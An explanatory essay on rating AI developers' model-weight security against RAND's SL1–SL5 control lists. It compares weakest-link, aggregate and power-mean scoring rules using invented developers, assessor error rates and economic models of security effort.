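# Weakest-link versus aggregate scoring of model-weight security controls

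## Model weights, RAND's security levels and the problem of a mixed record

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that encode its abilities. The weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or beyond the best of its day, fill terabytes of storage. Many leading developers keep the weights private and let customers query the model over the internet, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. Security experts have drawn up lists of measures for protecting weights. A developer usually meets some items on such a list and misses others, and turning that mixed record into one rating requires a rule. Two obvious options are to grade by the worst gap or by the share of items met, and they can give the same developer very different ratings.

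The list that later work builds on comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) concentrates on weights partly because they hold the result of all the expensive work that went into the model. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and a thief who steals the weights avoids that expense. To use the stolen model, the thief also needs its architecture (the structure the weights fit into), which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at under half a cent for about 750 words. Weights are also easier to guard than most of a developer's other secrets, because an engineer can memorise an architecture but not a terabyte of weights.

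Theft of weights is permanent, because the thief can easily make more copies and the developer has no way to find and delete them all. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly; the news stories it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on openly released models, notes that developers who publish their weights likewise cannot recall them, and that users can get round the safeguards with further training. Closing a security gap after a theft protects only later models, so a useful rating has to estimate whether a theft would succeed.

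The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security control* as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information. It can be hard to determine whether a developer has a given control. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024), NIST's guide to checking organisations that hold sensitive government data, allows an assessor two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". The second can mean either that something is wrong or that the assessor could not get enough information to decide. Anyone rating an AI developer from outside will probably often lack enough information, and a rating of "unmet" alone does not show which of the two meanings applies.

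RAND's controls also vary in how well they suit a yes-or-no check. An assessor can quickly check whether screens lock when nobody is using them, but can only guess whether management promotes "a security mindset", which is another of the controls. Some controls also repeat the same measure with stricter requirements at each level. For example, staff must install software updates within two weeks at the first level, within seven days on personal devices at the second, and within two days for critical security updates at the third.

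### How RAND built its levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to the report's conclusion), including government security specialists, security staff at frontier AI companies and two insider-threat specialists. They then worked in four steps.

RAND first sorts attacking operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the number and skill of the people, the time they spend, their budget and the access they start with. The classes nest by definition, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can.

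Next came the methods. The researchers collected 38 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access
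- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

RAND kept an attack vector if it found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought the vector new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were never made public.

The third step was to score how feasible each vector is for each attacker class, from 1 to 5. Each score covers a band of 20 percentage points, from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The imagined victim is an average technology company with only basic protections. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights, even if more work remains. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and some experts gave only ranges or comments.

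Finally, the researchers assigned controls to five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each attacker class. A control against an attack vector goes into the lowest level whose attacker class scores above 1 on that vector. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so controls against bribed employees belong in SL3, which is where RAND's insider threat programme first appears.

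| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Sample controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateurs: one person of limited skill, several days, up to $1,000 | 128-bit encryption of the weights; multifactor authentication; automatic screen locks |
| SL2 | OC2, opportunistic professionals: one capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops; hardware security keys; a penetration test by an accredited outside firm |
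| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or an employee with access | Access to weights only through interfaces that hinder copying; approval of sensitive code by two people; background checks on all employees |
| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading state agencies and similar bodies: 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; no phones or laptops near the weights; a security team of about 100 |
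| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states: 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a completely isolated network or in purpose-built tamperproof hardware; armed guards at all times; formal verification of key hardware |

RAND started with the placement rule, then went back to the experts several times to account for interactions between controls and the need for backups when one fails. This changed where some controls appear. Social engineering (tricking staff into giving up access) already scores 3 for amateurs, so the rule would put every defence against it in SL1, but the fake phishing attacks that a security team runs on its own staff appear in SL2. An assessor therefore cannot assume that each missing control leaves one identifiable attack open to one identifiable class of attacker.

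The threshold also leaves some risk in place by design. A control can stay off a level's list even if the attack it prevents would work for that level's attackers up to one time in five. RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the combined odds. At a 20 percent success rate, five independent attempts would have about a 67 percent chance of at least one success. That is the chance of a step towards the weights, and full theft is harder. Still, a developer with every SL3 control in place has a reasonable chance of keeping out crime syndicates, but no guarantee.

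### A goal and a list

Each level has two parts, a security goal and a benchmark, which people who talk about "meeting SL3" often conflate. The goal is an outcome, which for SL3 is a system that can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and insider threats. The benchmark is the list of controls that RAND's experts thought such a system would roughly need. A developer can know for certain that it has implemented every control on the list, but it can only predict whether it has reached the goal, because that depends on what attackers could do.

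*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force, keeps RAND's goal for SL5 almost unchanged but sets its own list of controls. One of RAND's two storage options for SL5 lets no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network that holds the weights. The draft instead puts a physical limit on bandwidth at the edge of each "weight enclave" and sends anything larger out on encrypted physical media. RAND calls for protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets, while the draft proposes a private vetting scheme with five tiers and leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough. Some of the differences arise because the draft covers other assets as well as weights, and includes only requirements that take years to prepare. But a developer could one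 day satisfy either list and fail the other, and have the same real chance of stopping a foreign intelligence agency whichever one it satisfied.

RAND's own lists also allow substitutes. The SL3 control on interfaces has three alternatives: functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse, an environment that caps total output, or an isolated network. The security team may add others. More generally, NIST calls a measure a compensating control if an organisation uses it in place of a recommended one and it gives equivalent or comparable protection. Excellent encryption would not compensate for missing background checks, because it does a different job.

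The relationship between the list and the goal is also ambiguous, and I think this causes much of the scoring problem.

RAND describes each benchmark as the estimated minimum requirements of a system that meets the goal. Read strictly, this makes every control necessary, so a developer that omits one can't meet the goal. RAND also describes the benchmarks as systems that "roughly achieve" the levels, which means the whole list is sufficient. If the list is sufficient but not every item is necessary, a developer that lacks one item may still be safe, and nobody can tell from the list alone. RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the levels to the know-how behind AI models and uses both descriptions too. One chapter defines a level as a bundle of measures sufficient against that level's attackers, and another describes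 the list as estimated minimum requirements.

### Meeting part of a list

RAND's benchmarks appear to call for weakest-link scoring, because from SL2 up the first line of each one requires the organisation to have implemented all the controls of the earlier levels. RAND's overview tables list 26 controls for SL1 and add 40 for SL2, so a developer needs all 66 for SL2, and more for each level after that. A company that kept its weights on an isolated network behind armed guards, but whose office screens never locked, would fall short of SL1 and therefore of every level above it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also call their levels cumulative. The requirement follows from RAND's nested attacker classes, since a state agency can use any opening that an amateur can. RAND adds that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another.

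The same clause has less effect if an assessor counts lines in the table. RAND lists it as a single line, so a missing SL1 control would count as one miss out of 41 at SL2.

RAND also warns that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions, not replace them. In a separate study of security rules in other high-risk industries, RAND names four things that a compliance regime needs: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The benchmarks provide only a version of the security requirements.

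RAND says the benchmarks can help show whether a developer's security "consistently falls short" of what experts expect at a level, as opposed to reaching similar goals in a slightly different way. "Consistently" is an odd word if a single gap is fatal, because it implies several lapses, and an unlocked screen is only one. In its conclusion, RAND is looser still, saying that organisations can use the levels to assess whether they "roughly meet the threshold". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated the "consistently falls short" sentence almost word for word two years later, so the wording was not a drafting slip.

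The two positions are probably compatible. The cumulative clause describes a reference system, which has everything on the lists up to its level. The remark about falling short is about how a real company compares with that reference. On this reading, the clause specifies what a developer should build, but not how an assessor should grade a company that has built most of it. RAND advises on the order in which to build, but gives no rule for whether a company with one gap fails the whole level or gets partial credit, such as nine tenths of the credit for nine tenths of a list.

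The report also does not say which gaps matter most, and its interviews suggest why. The experts agreed more about which controls belong on each list than about which ones contribute most to security, and they disagreed more at higher levels. At SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 list would already stop every attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not rank the measures within a level and leave that to each organisation. Anyone who wants to give some controls more weight than others therefore needs another source for the weights.

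Suppose an assessor finds that a developer has all of the SL1 controls in place, 36 of the 40 that SL2 adds, and a handful from SL4. Under the cumulative clause, this is an SL1 developer. But if the four gaps have good substitutes, or don't amount to a pattern, the assessor could call it roughly SL2 based on RAND's other remarks. Which level should the assessor report, and which four controls would have to be missing for the answer to change?

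## The scoring rules defined, with a worked comparison

An assessor who checks a developer against RAND's lists records a yes or no for each control. A scoring rule is a formula that turns these answers into a rating. The levels run from 1 to K. Level k adds n_k controls to the list, and the developer meets m_k of them.

The weakest-link rule gives the highest level at which the developer meets every control, both at that level and at every level below it. The rating is the largest k for which m_j = n_j at every level j from 1 to k. A developer that misses any SL1 control gets no level. The rule uses RAND's cumulative clause for grading. Only the lowest level with a missed control affects the rating, so among developers that meet every SL1 control, one that misses a single SL2 control gets the same SL1 rating as one that misses them all.

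The share of controls met is the number met divided by the number listed, regardless of level: (m₁ + … + m_K) / (n₁ + … + n_K).

A weighted sum gives each control i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1, and adds up w_i × x_i, where x_i is 1 for a met control and 0 for an unmet one. With equal weights, the score is the share of controls met. Controls can also be scored more finely than met or unmet. Léveillé and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues*, ask an analyst to rate each control's effectiveness between 0 and 1 for each security objective (such as confidentiality) on each asset.

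Per-level shares are the K separate fractions m_k / n_k. An assessor can publish them as they are, or average them so that each level counts equally however many controls it has. A third option is to set a pass mark, say 95%, and report the highest level for which the developer reaches the mark at that level and every level below it. A pass mark of 100% is equivalent to the weakest-link rule.

The highest-control rule scores a developer at the highest level where it meets at least one control, which is the largest k with m_k ≥ 1. It is a bad rule, but easy to apply by accident. People apply it when they hear that a developer keeps its weights on a completely isolated network and conclude that the developer has SL5 security.

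Exam boards face the same choice. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) calls a rule conjunctive if a student must pass every part, compensatory if the parts add up to one total, and disjunctive if passing any one part is enough. These correspond to the weakest-link rule, the aggregate rules and the highest-control rule, respectively.

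### Two invented developers

Suppose a list has 100 controls: 20 at SL1, 30 at SL2, 30 at SL3 and 20 at SL4. (RAND's lists are longer, with about 40 new controls at each level from SL2 to SL4.) Developer A meets 20, 30, 29 and 0 of the controls at the four levels, in order. Developer B meets 20, 29, 28 and 10.

| Rule | Developer A | Developer B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | SL2 | SL1 | A |
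| Share of all 100 controls | 79% | 87% | B |
| Average of the four per-level shares | 74% | 85% | B |
| Per-level shares with a 95% pass mark | SL3 | SL2 | A |
| Highest control | SL3 | SL4 | B |

A has one gap up to SL3 and has not started on SL4. B has three gaps up to SL3, one of them at SL2, but has implemented ten SL4 controls, half the total. B scores higher on the plain share because those ten controls more than offset its two extra gaps. Any two SL4 controls would have tied the scores, and any three would have put B ahead.

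Weighting the lower levels more heavily can put A ahead, but only if the weights fall steeply from one level to the next. A has one more control than B at SL2 and one more at SL3, while B has ten more at SL4. If every control at level k has the same weight w_k, A leads only when w₂ + w₃ is greater than 10 × w₄. Halving the weight at each level from SL1 to SL4 (8, 4, 2, 1) isn't enough, since 4 + 2 is less than 10. Dividing it by three (27, 9, 3, 1) is enough, since 9 + 3 is greater than 10, and A leads by 97.5% to 97.3%.

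To guarantee that no number of higher-level controls can outweigh a single lower-level one, an assessor using whole-number weights on this list would need at least 1 for each SL4 control, 21 for SL3, 651 for SL2 and 20,181 for SL1. With these weights, a weighted sum can reproduce the weakest-link order, with ties broken by counting, but asking experts how important each control is would not produce them.

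Assessors should also set weights by the trade-offs they would accept, not by importance. OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building the indices that rank countries, points out that people usually choose weights to express importance, but a sum treats them as rates of exchange. If background checks have a weight of 2 and screen locks a weight of 1, two controls like screen locks make up for having no background checks. An assessor who would reject that trade shouldn't use those weights, even if background checks are twice as important.

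Weights are also hard to obtain in practice. One common method gives each expert a budget of points to spread over the items, and the OECD says it works best with no more than 10 to 12 items. Beyond that, the experts start to contradict themselves, and RAND's lists are far longer. Other methods derive weights from each control's chance of stopping an attack, but Léveillé and Jaskolka note that nobody is likely to know those chances accurately in a real organisation. Equal weights avoid these problems, but they commit the assessor to the view that a screen lock is worth as much as an insider threat programme.

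Any weighted sum also assumes that each control adds the same amount regardless of which others are in place. The OECD calls this a very strong condition and gives a counterexample from ecology, where several acidifying pollutants together harm plants much more than the sum of their separate effects. Security controls interact at least as much. RAND asks for logs of sensitive interactions at SL2 and for people to monitor those interactions at SL3. A log will rarely stop a theft in progress if nobody reads it. Léveillé and Jaskolka partly address this by letting the analyst declare that one control requires another, which rules out some combinations before scoring starts.

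### How far one control can make up for another

Compensation is the degree to which a met control can make up for an unmet one in the final score. People who build country indices have studied it for decades, and they have a formula that covers the whole range. It is the power mean. Given scores y₁ to y_m and weights that add up to 1, the power mean of order r is

M_r = (w₁y₁^r + … + w_m y_m^r)^(1/r)

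At r = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. As r falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score. Mazziotta and Pareto (2020), in *Composite Indices Construction*, label the arithmetic mean compensatory, the geometric mean partially compensatory and the minimum non-compensatory. Lowering r reduces the result unless all the scores are equal, so a lower r penalises uneven scores more heavily.

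*Aggregation methods* (Caperna, 2023), a set of European Commission training slides, illustrates this with meals scored separately for safety and taste. The table uses Caperna's three meals and adds the harmonic mean (r = −1) and the minimum.

| Mean | Safe 9, tasty 2 | Safe 1, tasty 10 | Safe 5, tasty 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (r = 1) | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Geometric (r → 0) | 4.2 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
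| Harmonic (r = −1) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Minimum (r → −∞) | 2 | 1 | 5 |

If meals are scored on taste and safety, the arithmetic mean ranks a delicious but poisonous meal equal to a safe but bland one, and ranks both above a meal that is decent on both counts. The geometric mean already ranks the decent meal above the other two.

Real rankings also change a lot with the scoring rule. When the OECD recalculated an index of technological achievement for 23 countries, using equal weights throughout, South Korea fell from 5th on the arithmetic mean to 16th on the geometric mean, while Belgium rose from 14th to 9th. Mazziotta and Pareto compared two Italian regions on five measures of well-being and found that Valle d'Aosta has the better average but Liguria has the better minimum.

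Correlations between scores don't show how much compensation to allow. Mazziotta and Pareto give the example of hospital beds and hospital doctors. Places with many of one usually have many of the other, but extra doctors don't make up for missing beds. Similarly, developers that encrypt their weights well probably also tend to vet their staff, but this is no reason to let a high encryption score offset a low vetting score.

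When every control is scored yes or no, with equal weights and r above 0, the power mean is the share of controls met raised to the power 1/r. At r = ½, for example, A's 79% becomes 62% and B's 87% becomes 76%. Every r above 0 ranks developers in the same order. At r = 0 or below, a single unmet control reduces the whole score to zero. To get partial compensation from a power mean, an assessor therefore needs graded scores, such as effectiveness ratings or the per-level shares.

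A's per-level shares are 100%, 100%, 97% and 0%, so their geometric mean and minimum are both zero. B's are 100%, 97%, 93% and 50%, with a geometric mean of 82% and a minimum of 50%. B is ahead on the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. This may seem odd, because the minimum allows no compensation, yet the weakest-link rule puts A ahead.

This is because the weakest-link rule takes several minimums. It takes one over the SL1 controls, then one over SL1 and SL2 together, then one over SL1 to SL3, and the score is the highest level the developer reaches before a gap appears. A's empty SL4 column does not affect its score, because A already fails at SL3 and the SL4 controls would count only if it passed. A single minimum over all four levels penalises A for lacking SL4 controls. Both approaches are non-compensatory, but they apply the minimum to different sets of controls.

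### Which controls to count

Removing the SL4 controls from the list gives A the higher share instead of B. A now meets 79 of 80 controls (98.75%) and B meets 77 of 80 (96.25%), although the scoring rule and both developers' defences are unchanged. The weakest-link ratings stay at SL2 for A and SL1 for B.

On the shorter list, which stops at SL3, A does at least as well as B at every level. No sensible rule that works from the level counts can put B ahead, so the average and the minimum give the same order. Weights on individual controls could still favour B if it has the one SL3 control that A lacks and that control is very important. Mazziotta and Pareto suggest publishing the minimum and the average as the two ends of an interval. On the shorter list, the interval is 96.7% to 98.9% for A and 93.3% to 96.7% for B, so A's minimum equals B's average. With SL4 included, the intervals are 0%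 to 74% for A and 50% to 85% for B.

Which list to use depends on the question. The list up to SL3 is a natural choice for judging whether a developer can keep out crime syndicates, which is the SL3 goal, although some SL4 controls would help against syndicates too. For measuring how much work a developer has done, all 100 controls belong in the count. A published share is close to meaningless unless readers know which controls are in the denominator, and I'd want to know that before asking about the formula.

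How a list is divided into lines matters for the same reason. One line of RAND's SL3 table covers all the measures in a separate NIST standard, while another covers a cap on the number of queries from one set of credentials. Each counts for one point in a plain share. If RAND had listed the NIST measures separately, a developer that lacked them would have a far lower share with the same defences. Its weakest-link rating would not change, because a developer that fails the single line fails at least one of its parts.

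Overlapping items cause a related distortion. The OECD warns that two indicators measuring the same thing give it double weight. RAND's deadlines for software updates get stricter from SL1 to SL3, so a developer that updates everything within two days gets three points for one practice. But removing every overlap would go too far. The OECD cites an index of online business in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website are strongly correlated (0.88), and leaves open whether they measure one thing or two. It suggests testing an index first by removing and restoring individual indicators, and only later by changing the formula.

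### Mistakes by the assessor

The comparison so far assumes that the assessor makes no errors. Suppose instead that a developer meets all 80 controls up to SL3, but the assessor has a 2% chance of wrongly marking each one as unmet, independently of the others. Under weakest-link scoring, the developer gets SL3 only if the assessor makes no mistakes, and the chance of that is 0.98⁸⁰, or about 20%. On average, the assessor would still mark 98% of the controls as met.

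The rating can be wrong by more than one level. The chance of getting through the 20 SL1 controls without an error is 67%, and through the first 50 controls it is 36%. The flawless developer therefore gets no level at all 33% of the time, which is the most likely result, SL1 30% of the time, SL2 17% of the time and SL3 20% of the time. With RAND's own tables, which list 106 controls up to SL3, the chance of a correct rating drops to 12%. To give a flawless developer a 90% chance of SL3 on the 80-control list, the assessor would have to reduce the error rate to about 0.13%, or one mistake in 760 checks.

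Clustered errors distort the weakest-link rating much less than independent ones. Suppose the 80 controls fall into eight groups of ten, and the assessor gets each group either wholly right or wholly wrong, with the same 2% chance of being wrong. The flawless developer now gets SL3 with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. If all 80 answers are right or wrong together, the probability is 98%. The average share is 98% in all three cases, but clustering makes any one share less reliable. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is 1.6 percentage points with independent errors, 4.9 with eight groups and 14 if all the answers go wrong together. Real errors are probably between independent and fully clustered, so 20% is a pessimistic figure for a 2% error rate.

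The opposite mistake is to mark a real gap as met. Developer A has one gap among the 80 controls, so if the assessor overlooks it 2% of the time and makes no other errors, A gets an undeserved SL3 in 2% of assessments. If the assessor also marks met controls as unmet at the earlier rate, A's other 79 controls must all be marked correctly as well, and the chance falls to 0.02 × 0.98⁷⁹, or about 0.4%. B gets an undeserved SL3 only if the assessor overlooks three gaps at once. With independent errors and no others, that happens 8 times in a million. Clustering matters here too, because it makes an undeserved SL3 more likely. If the assessor overlooks B's three gaps either together or not at all, B's chance rises to 2%.

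Under the weakest-link rule, a pass is much more reliable than a fail. Suppose half of all developers meet all 80 controls and the other half miss exactly one, and the assessor has an independent 2% chance of misjudging each control, whether or not the developer meets it. Then 98% of the developers that get SL3 meet all 80 controls, but so do 45% of those that are denied it.

Möltner and colleagues found the same pattern in real exams. They studied 147 medical students at Heidelberg who had to pass two written papers and a practical test, and used a statistical model to estimate how many had the required knowledge. Each test was fairly reliable by the usual standard, scoring over 0.75 out of 1. Requiring students to pass all three let through only 17% of the unqualified students, compared with about a third for each test alone. It also failed 3.5% of the qualified students, compared with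 at most 2% for any one test. Because so few students were unqualified, only 36% of those who failed lacked the required knowledge.

Möltner and colleagues found that when students had to pass all three tests, the combined decision agreed with the students' estimated true standing about as well as the best of the three tests did, after allowing for chance. They therefore considered it too simple to say, as testing specialists often do, that the least reliable part controls the result when students must pass every part.

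The Heidelberg students could retake each test twice. If they learned nothing in between, the retakes would cut wrongful failures to about 0.2% of qualified students, but more than half of the unqualified students would eventually pass. An assessor who double-checks every "unmet" finding makes a similar tradeoff. If the second check is independent of the first, the flawless developer's chance of SL3 rises from 20% to 97%, but the chance of overlooking a given real gap rises from 2% to about 4%. That seems worthwhile for most purposes, at least while the chance of overlooking a gap stays small.

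The share of controls met is much steadier, but that doesn't make it better at finding gaps. With the same 2% error rate in both directions, a developer that meets all 80 controls scores 98.0% on average, and a developer with one gap scores 96.8%. This 1.2-point difference is smaller than the standard deviation of either score, so one assessment can't reliably tell the two apart. *Een vergelijking van compensatoir en conjunctief toetsen in het hoger onderwijs*, a Dutch comparison of the two approaches in higher education, makes the general point that compensatory testing is also unreliable, and that the approaches differ in which kind of error is more common. Avoiding wrongful failures can mean accepting more wrongful passes.

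The highest-control rule has the weakest-link rule's problem in reverse. A meets none of the 20 SL4 controls, so the assessor has 20 chances to mark one of them as met by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 2% for each control, A gets an SL4 rating about a third of the time.

A pass mark slightly below 100% prevents many wrongful failures. On the invented list, a 95% mark allows one unmet control at each level, which raises the flawless developer's chance of SL3 from 20% to 73% with no double-checking. But a developer with three real gaps, one at each level, also gets SL3, even from an assessor who makes no mistakes. The result is the same whether the missing SL1 control is the screen lock or the encryption of the weights.

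## Economic models: weakest link, total effort and best shot

Economists have long used minimums and sums to describe how people's separate efforts combine into a public good, such as a flood wall. Everyone in the group enjoys a public good, including those who contributed nothing. Economists traditionally assumed that the total is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that other rules also matter in practice. In the weakest-link case, the group gets only as much as its smallest contribution, so any member can limit the total by contributing little. In the best-shot case, the group gets as much as its largest contribution, and the smaller ones add nothing.

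Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), applied the three cases to computer systems and illustrated them with a walled city. The city's safety may depend on the combined work of everyone who builds the wall (total effort), on the wall's height at its lowest point (weakest link), or on the height of the tallest of several walls (best shot). Varian's motivating example was teams of programmers and system administrators whose work determines whether a system is reliable. Staff at an AI developer are in a similar situation.

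### Two teams with unequal stakes

In Varian's model, agent i chooses an effort x_i, pays c_i for each unit of it, and receives a value v_i if the system works. The system works with probability P(F), where F is the sum, the minimum or the maximum of the efforts. The agent's expected payoff is

P(F) × v_i − c_i × x_i

Suppose two teams at a developer protect the same weights, and their chance of success is P(F) = F / (1 + F), where F is their combined effort. Efforts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units then succeed 50%, 67%, 75% and 80% of the time. The office IT team values a secure system at 9, the infrastructure team values it at 16, and each unit of effort has a cost of 1 for either team. Working alone, the office team would stop at 2 units, because a third would raise its expected benefit by only 0.75. The infrastructure team would stop at 3.

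The table shows the Nash equilibria, the outcomes where neither team can gain by changing only its own effort. The last column shows what a manager would achieve by maximising the two teams' combined payoff.

| Case | Effort in equilibrium | System holds | With a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Infrastructure 3, office 0 | 75% | 80% |
| Weakest link | Both the same, anywhere from 0 to 2 | 0% to 67% | 72% |
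| Best shot | Infrastructure 3 alone, or office 2 alone | 75% or 67% | 80% |

Under total effort, the office team free-rides: it enjoys the protection without contributing. If it did contribute, the infrastructure team would raise the total only to 3. At that level, the office team's last bit of effort isn't worth its cost to the team, so it would cut back, and the infrastructure team would fill the gap until the office team was doing nothing. The agent with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, makes all the effort. The result still falls short of the manager's 80%, because the infrastructure team ignores the office team's benefit when it decides how much to do.

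The weakest-link game has many equilibria because neither team gains from doing more than the other. If both put in 1 unit, a second unit from one team costs 1 and leaves the minimum unchanged, while cutting back loses more protection than it saves in effort. The teams can therefore remain at a 50% success rate even though both would be better off at 2 units each. The office team wouldn't match effort above 2 units, so the agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio sets the limit. The manager's target is also lower than under total effort because each improvement requires more effort from both teams.

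In Varian's analysis of the best-shot case, the agent with the highest ratio does all the work. With these numbers, there is also an equilibrium where the office team puts in 2 units and the infrastructure team does nothing. The infrastructure team can't add to the office team's effort, so it would have to pay for 3 units of its own to raise the success rate from 67% to 75%. That increase is worth only 1.33 to a team that values the system at 16.

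If teams' costs vary at random, adding teams improves reliability under total effort because a larger group is more likely to include a very efficient team. It reduces reliability under weakest link because the group is also more likely to include a very reluctant one. If the teams are identical, the best weakest-link equilibrium is what a manager would choose, so any remaining problem is coordination.

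Moving in turn can solve that problem. If one team commits first and the other can see its choice, both choose 2 units in the weakest-link game, because the first team knows the second will match it. Under total effort, moving in turn can make things worse. An infrastructure team that moves first does nothing and leaves the office team to provide 2 units, so the success rate falls from 75% to 67%. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play such games in turn. Their results strongly supported the theory, which predicts the least free riding under weakest link and the most under best shot.

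Varian also compares legal remedies. Under total effort, fining the agent who can prevent failure most cheaply is enough, if the fine equals the other agents' losses. In the weakest-link case, a court should set a standard of due care and make any agent who falls below it pay for the others' losses. In the example, the right standard is about 2.5 units each, and the threat of liability makes even the office team willing to meet it. Other equilibria remain, but a published standard gives everyone the same level to aim for. A list of security controls can provide such a standard inside a company, even before anyone scores it.

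### Larger groups, and agents who can insure themselves

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?* (2008), extended the games to any number of agents and gave each agent a second option, which is to reduce the damage from an attack instead of preventing it. Each agent's expected utility is

U = M − pL(1 − s)(1 − H) − be − cs

- M is the agent's initial wealth.
- p is the probability that an attack arrives.
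- L is the agent's loss if an attack succeeds and the agent has no insurance.
- e is the agent's protection effort, from 0 to 1, and b is its cost per unit.
- s is the agent's self-insurance, from 0 to 1, and c is its cost per unit.
- H is the group's joint protection level, which is the mean of everyone's e under total effort, the minimum under weakest link and the maximum under best shot.

Self-insurance here is a measure, such as a backup, that reduces the loss from an attack but not its likelihood. It benefits only the agent who buys it, while protection goes into H, which all the agents share.

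Suppose that p is 0.2 and L is 100, so an unprotected agent expects to lose 20, and that full protection costs each agent b = 6. Assume for now that insurance costs more than 20, so nobody buys it. Under total effort with N agents, one agent's full protection raises the mean by 1/N and saves that agent 20/N. With three agents, the saving is 6.67, so everyone pays for protection. With four, it is 5, so nobody does, and each agent expects to lose 20 when all could have been fully protected for 6 each. Grossklags and colleagues express the condition for protection as pL > bN, whereas a planner would protect everyone whenever pL > b.

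In the weakest-link game with the same numbers, any common level of protection from 0 to 1 is an equilibrium. Each agent's expected cost falls from 20 at no protection to 6 at full protection. But Grossklags and colleagues show that full protection is fragile in large groups, because the chance that at least one agent defects grows with the size of the group. If each agent has a 5% chance of doing nothing, a group of ten has no protection 40% of the time. In a group of 25, the chance that the other 24 all protect themselves is 29%, so an agent who pays 6 for protection expects to save only 5.8 and has no reason to buy it.

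Cheap insurance gives agents an alternative to protection. If it costs 10, an agent in the weakest-link game prefers it whenever the lowest protection level in the group is below (pL − c)/(pL − b), which is 10/14, or about 0.71. Developers protecting weights mostly lack this option, because a backup restores deleted weights but does nothing about a stolen copy.

For the best-shot game, Grossklags and colleagues find no equilibrium with protection. If nobody protects the group, each agent wants to, but as soon as one does, the others want to stop. Identical agents who decide at the same moment therefore alternate between protecting and not protecting. Whether this contradicts Varian depends on whether the agents can settle who protects the group. A planner would settle it by appointing one agent. Once one agent protects fully, it spends 6 to avoid losing 20, and the others have no reason to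 act.

In a companion paper, *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (2008), Grossklags, Christin and Chuang let costs and losses vary between agents. They mention old systems that are worth little to the organisation but give a skilled attacker a way into the network. The team that runs such a system has little at stake, so its benefit-cost ratio is low. In Varian's weakest-link game, the lowest ratio limits everyone's security.

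### An attacker who chooses where to strike

In these games, attacks arrive with a fixed probability, whereas thieves who want model weights look for an easy way in. Varian sketches a simple contest where the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If the defender's ratio of cost to benefit is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to deter further attacks. If it is higher, the defender has to make the maximum effort, and the attacker still keeps attacking.

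Grossklags and colleagues also model an attacker who harms only the least protected agents. Each agent then tries to be slightly better protected than the worst, and for almost all parameter values the group spends more on protection than would be best for it overall. The model could describe rival AI developers facing a thief who would settle for any frontier model, but it fits the teams inside one developer poorly, because a theft through one team's systems harms them all.

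Azaiez and Bier (2004), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for Security in Reliability Systems*, worked out where a single defender should spend a limited budget. In engineering terms, a series system fails if any component fails, and a parallel system fails only if all of them do. Separate attack routes to the same weights are in series, since the thief needs only one, while successive barriers on one route are in parallel. The attacker can see the defences and chooses the plan with the lowest expected cost, and the defender tries to make that cost as high as possible.

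Suppose an attacker can try three routes, which cost $10,000, $20,000 and $40,000, and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The attacker starts with the cheapest and moves to the next after a failure, so the expected cost is 10,000 + ½ × 20,000 + ¼ × 40,000, or $30,000. The defender has $50,000, and each dollar they spend on a route adds a dollar to the cost of attacking it.

| How the defender spends $50,000 | Cost of attacking each route | Expected cost to the attacker |
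|---|---|---|
| All on the hardest route | $10,000, $20,000, $90,000 | $42,500 |
| Equally on all three | $26,667, $36,667, $56,667 | About $59,000 |
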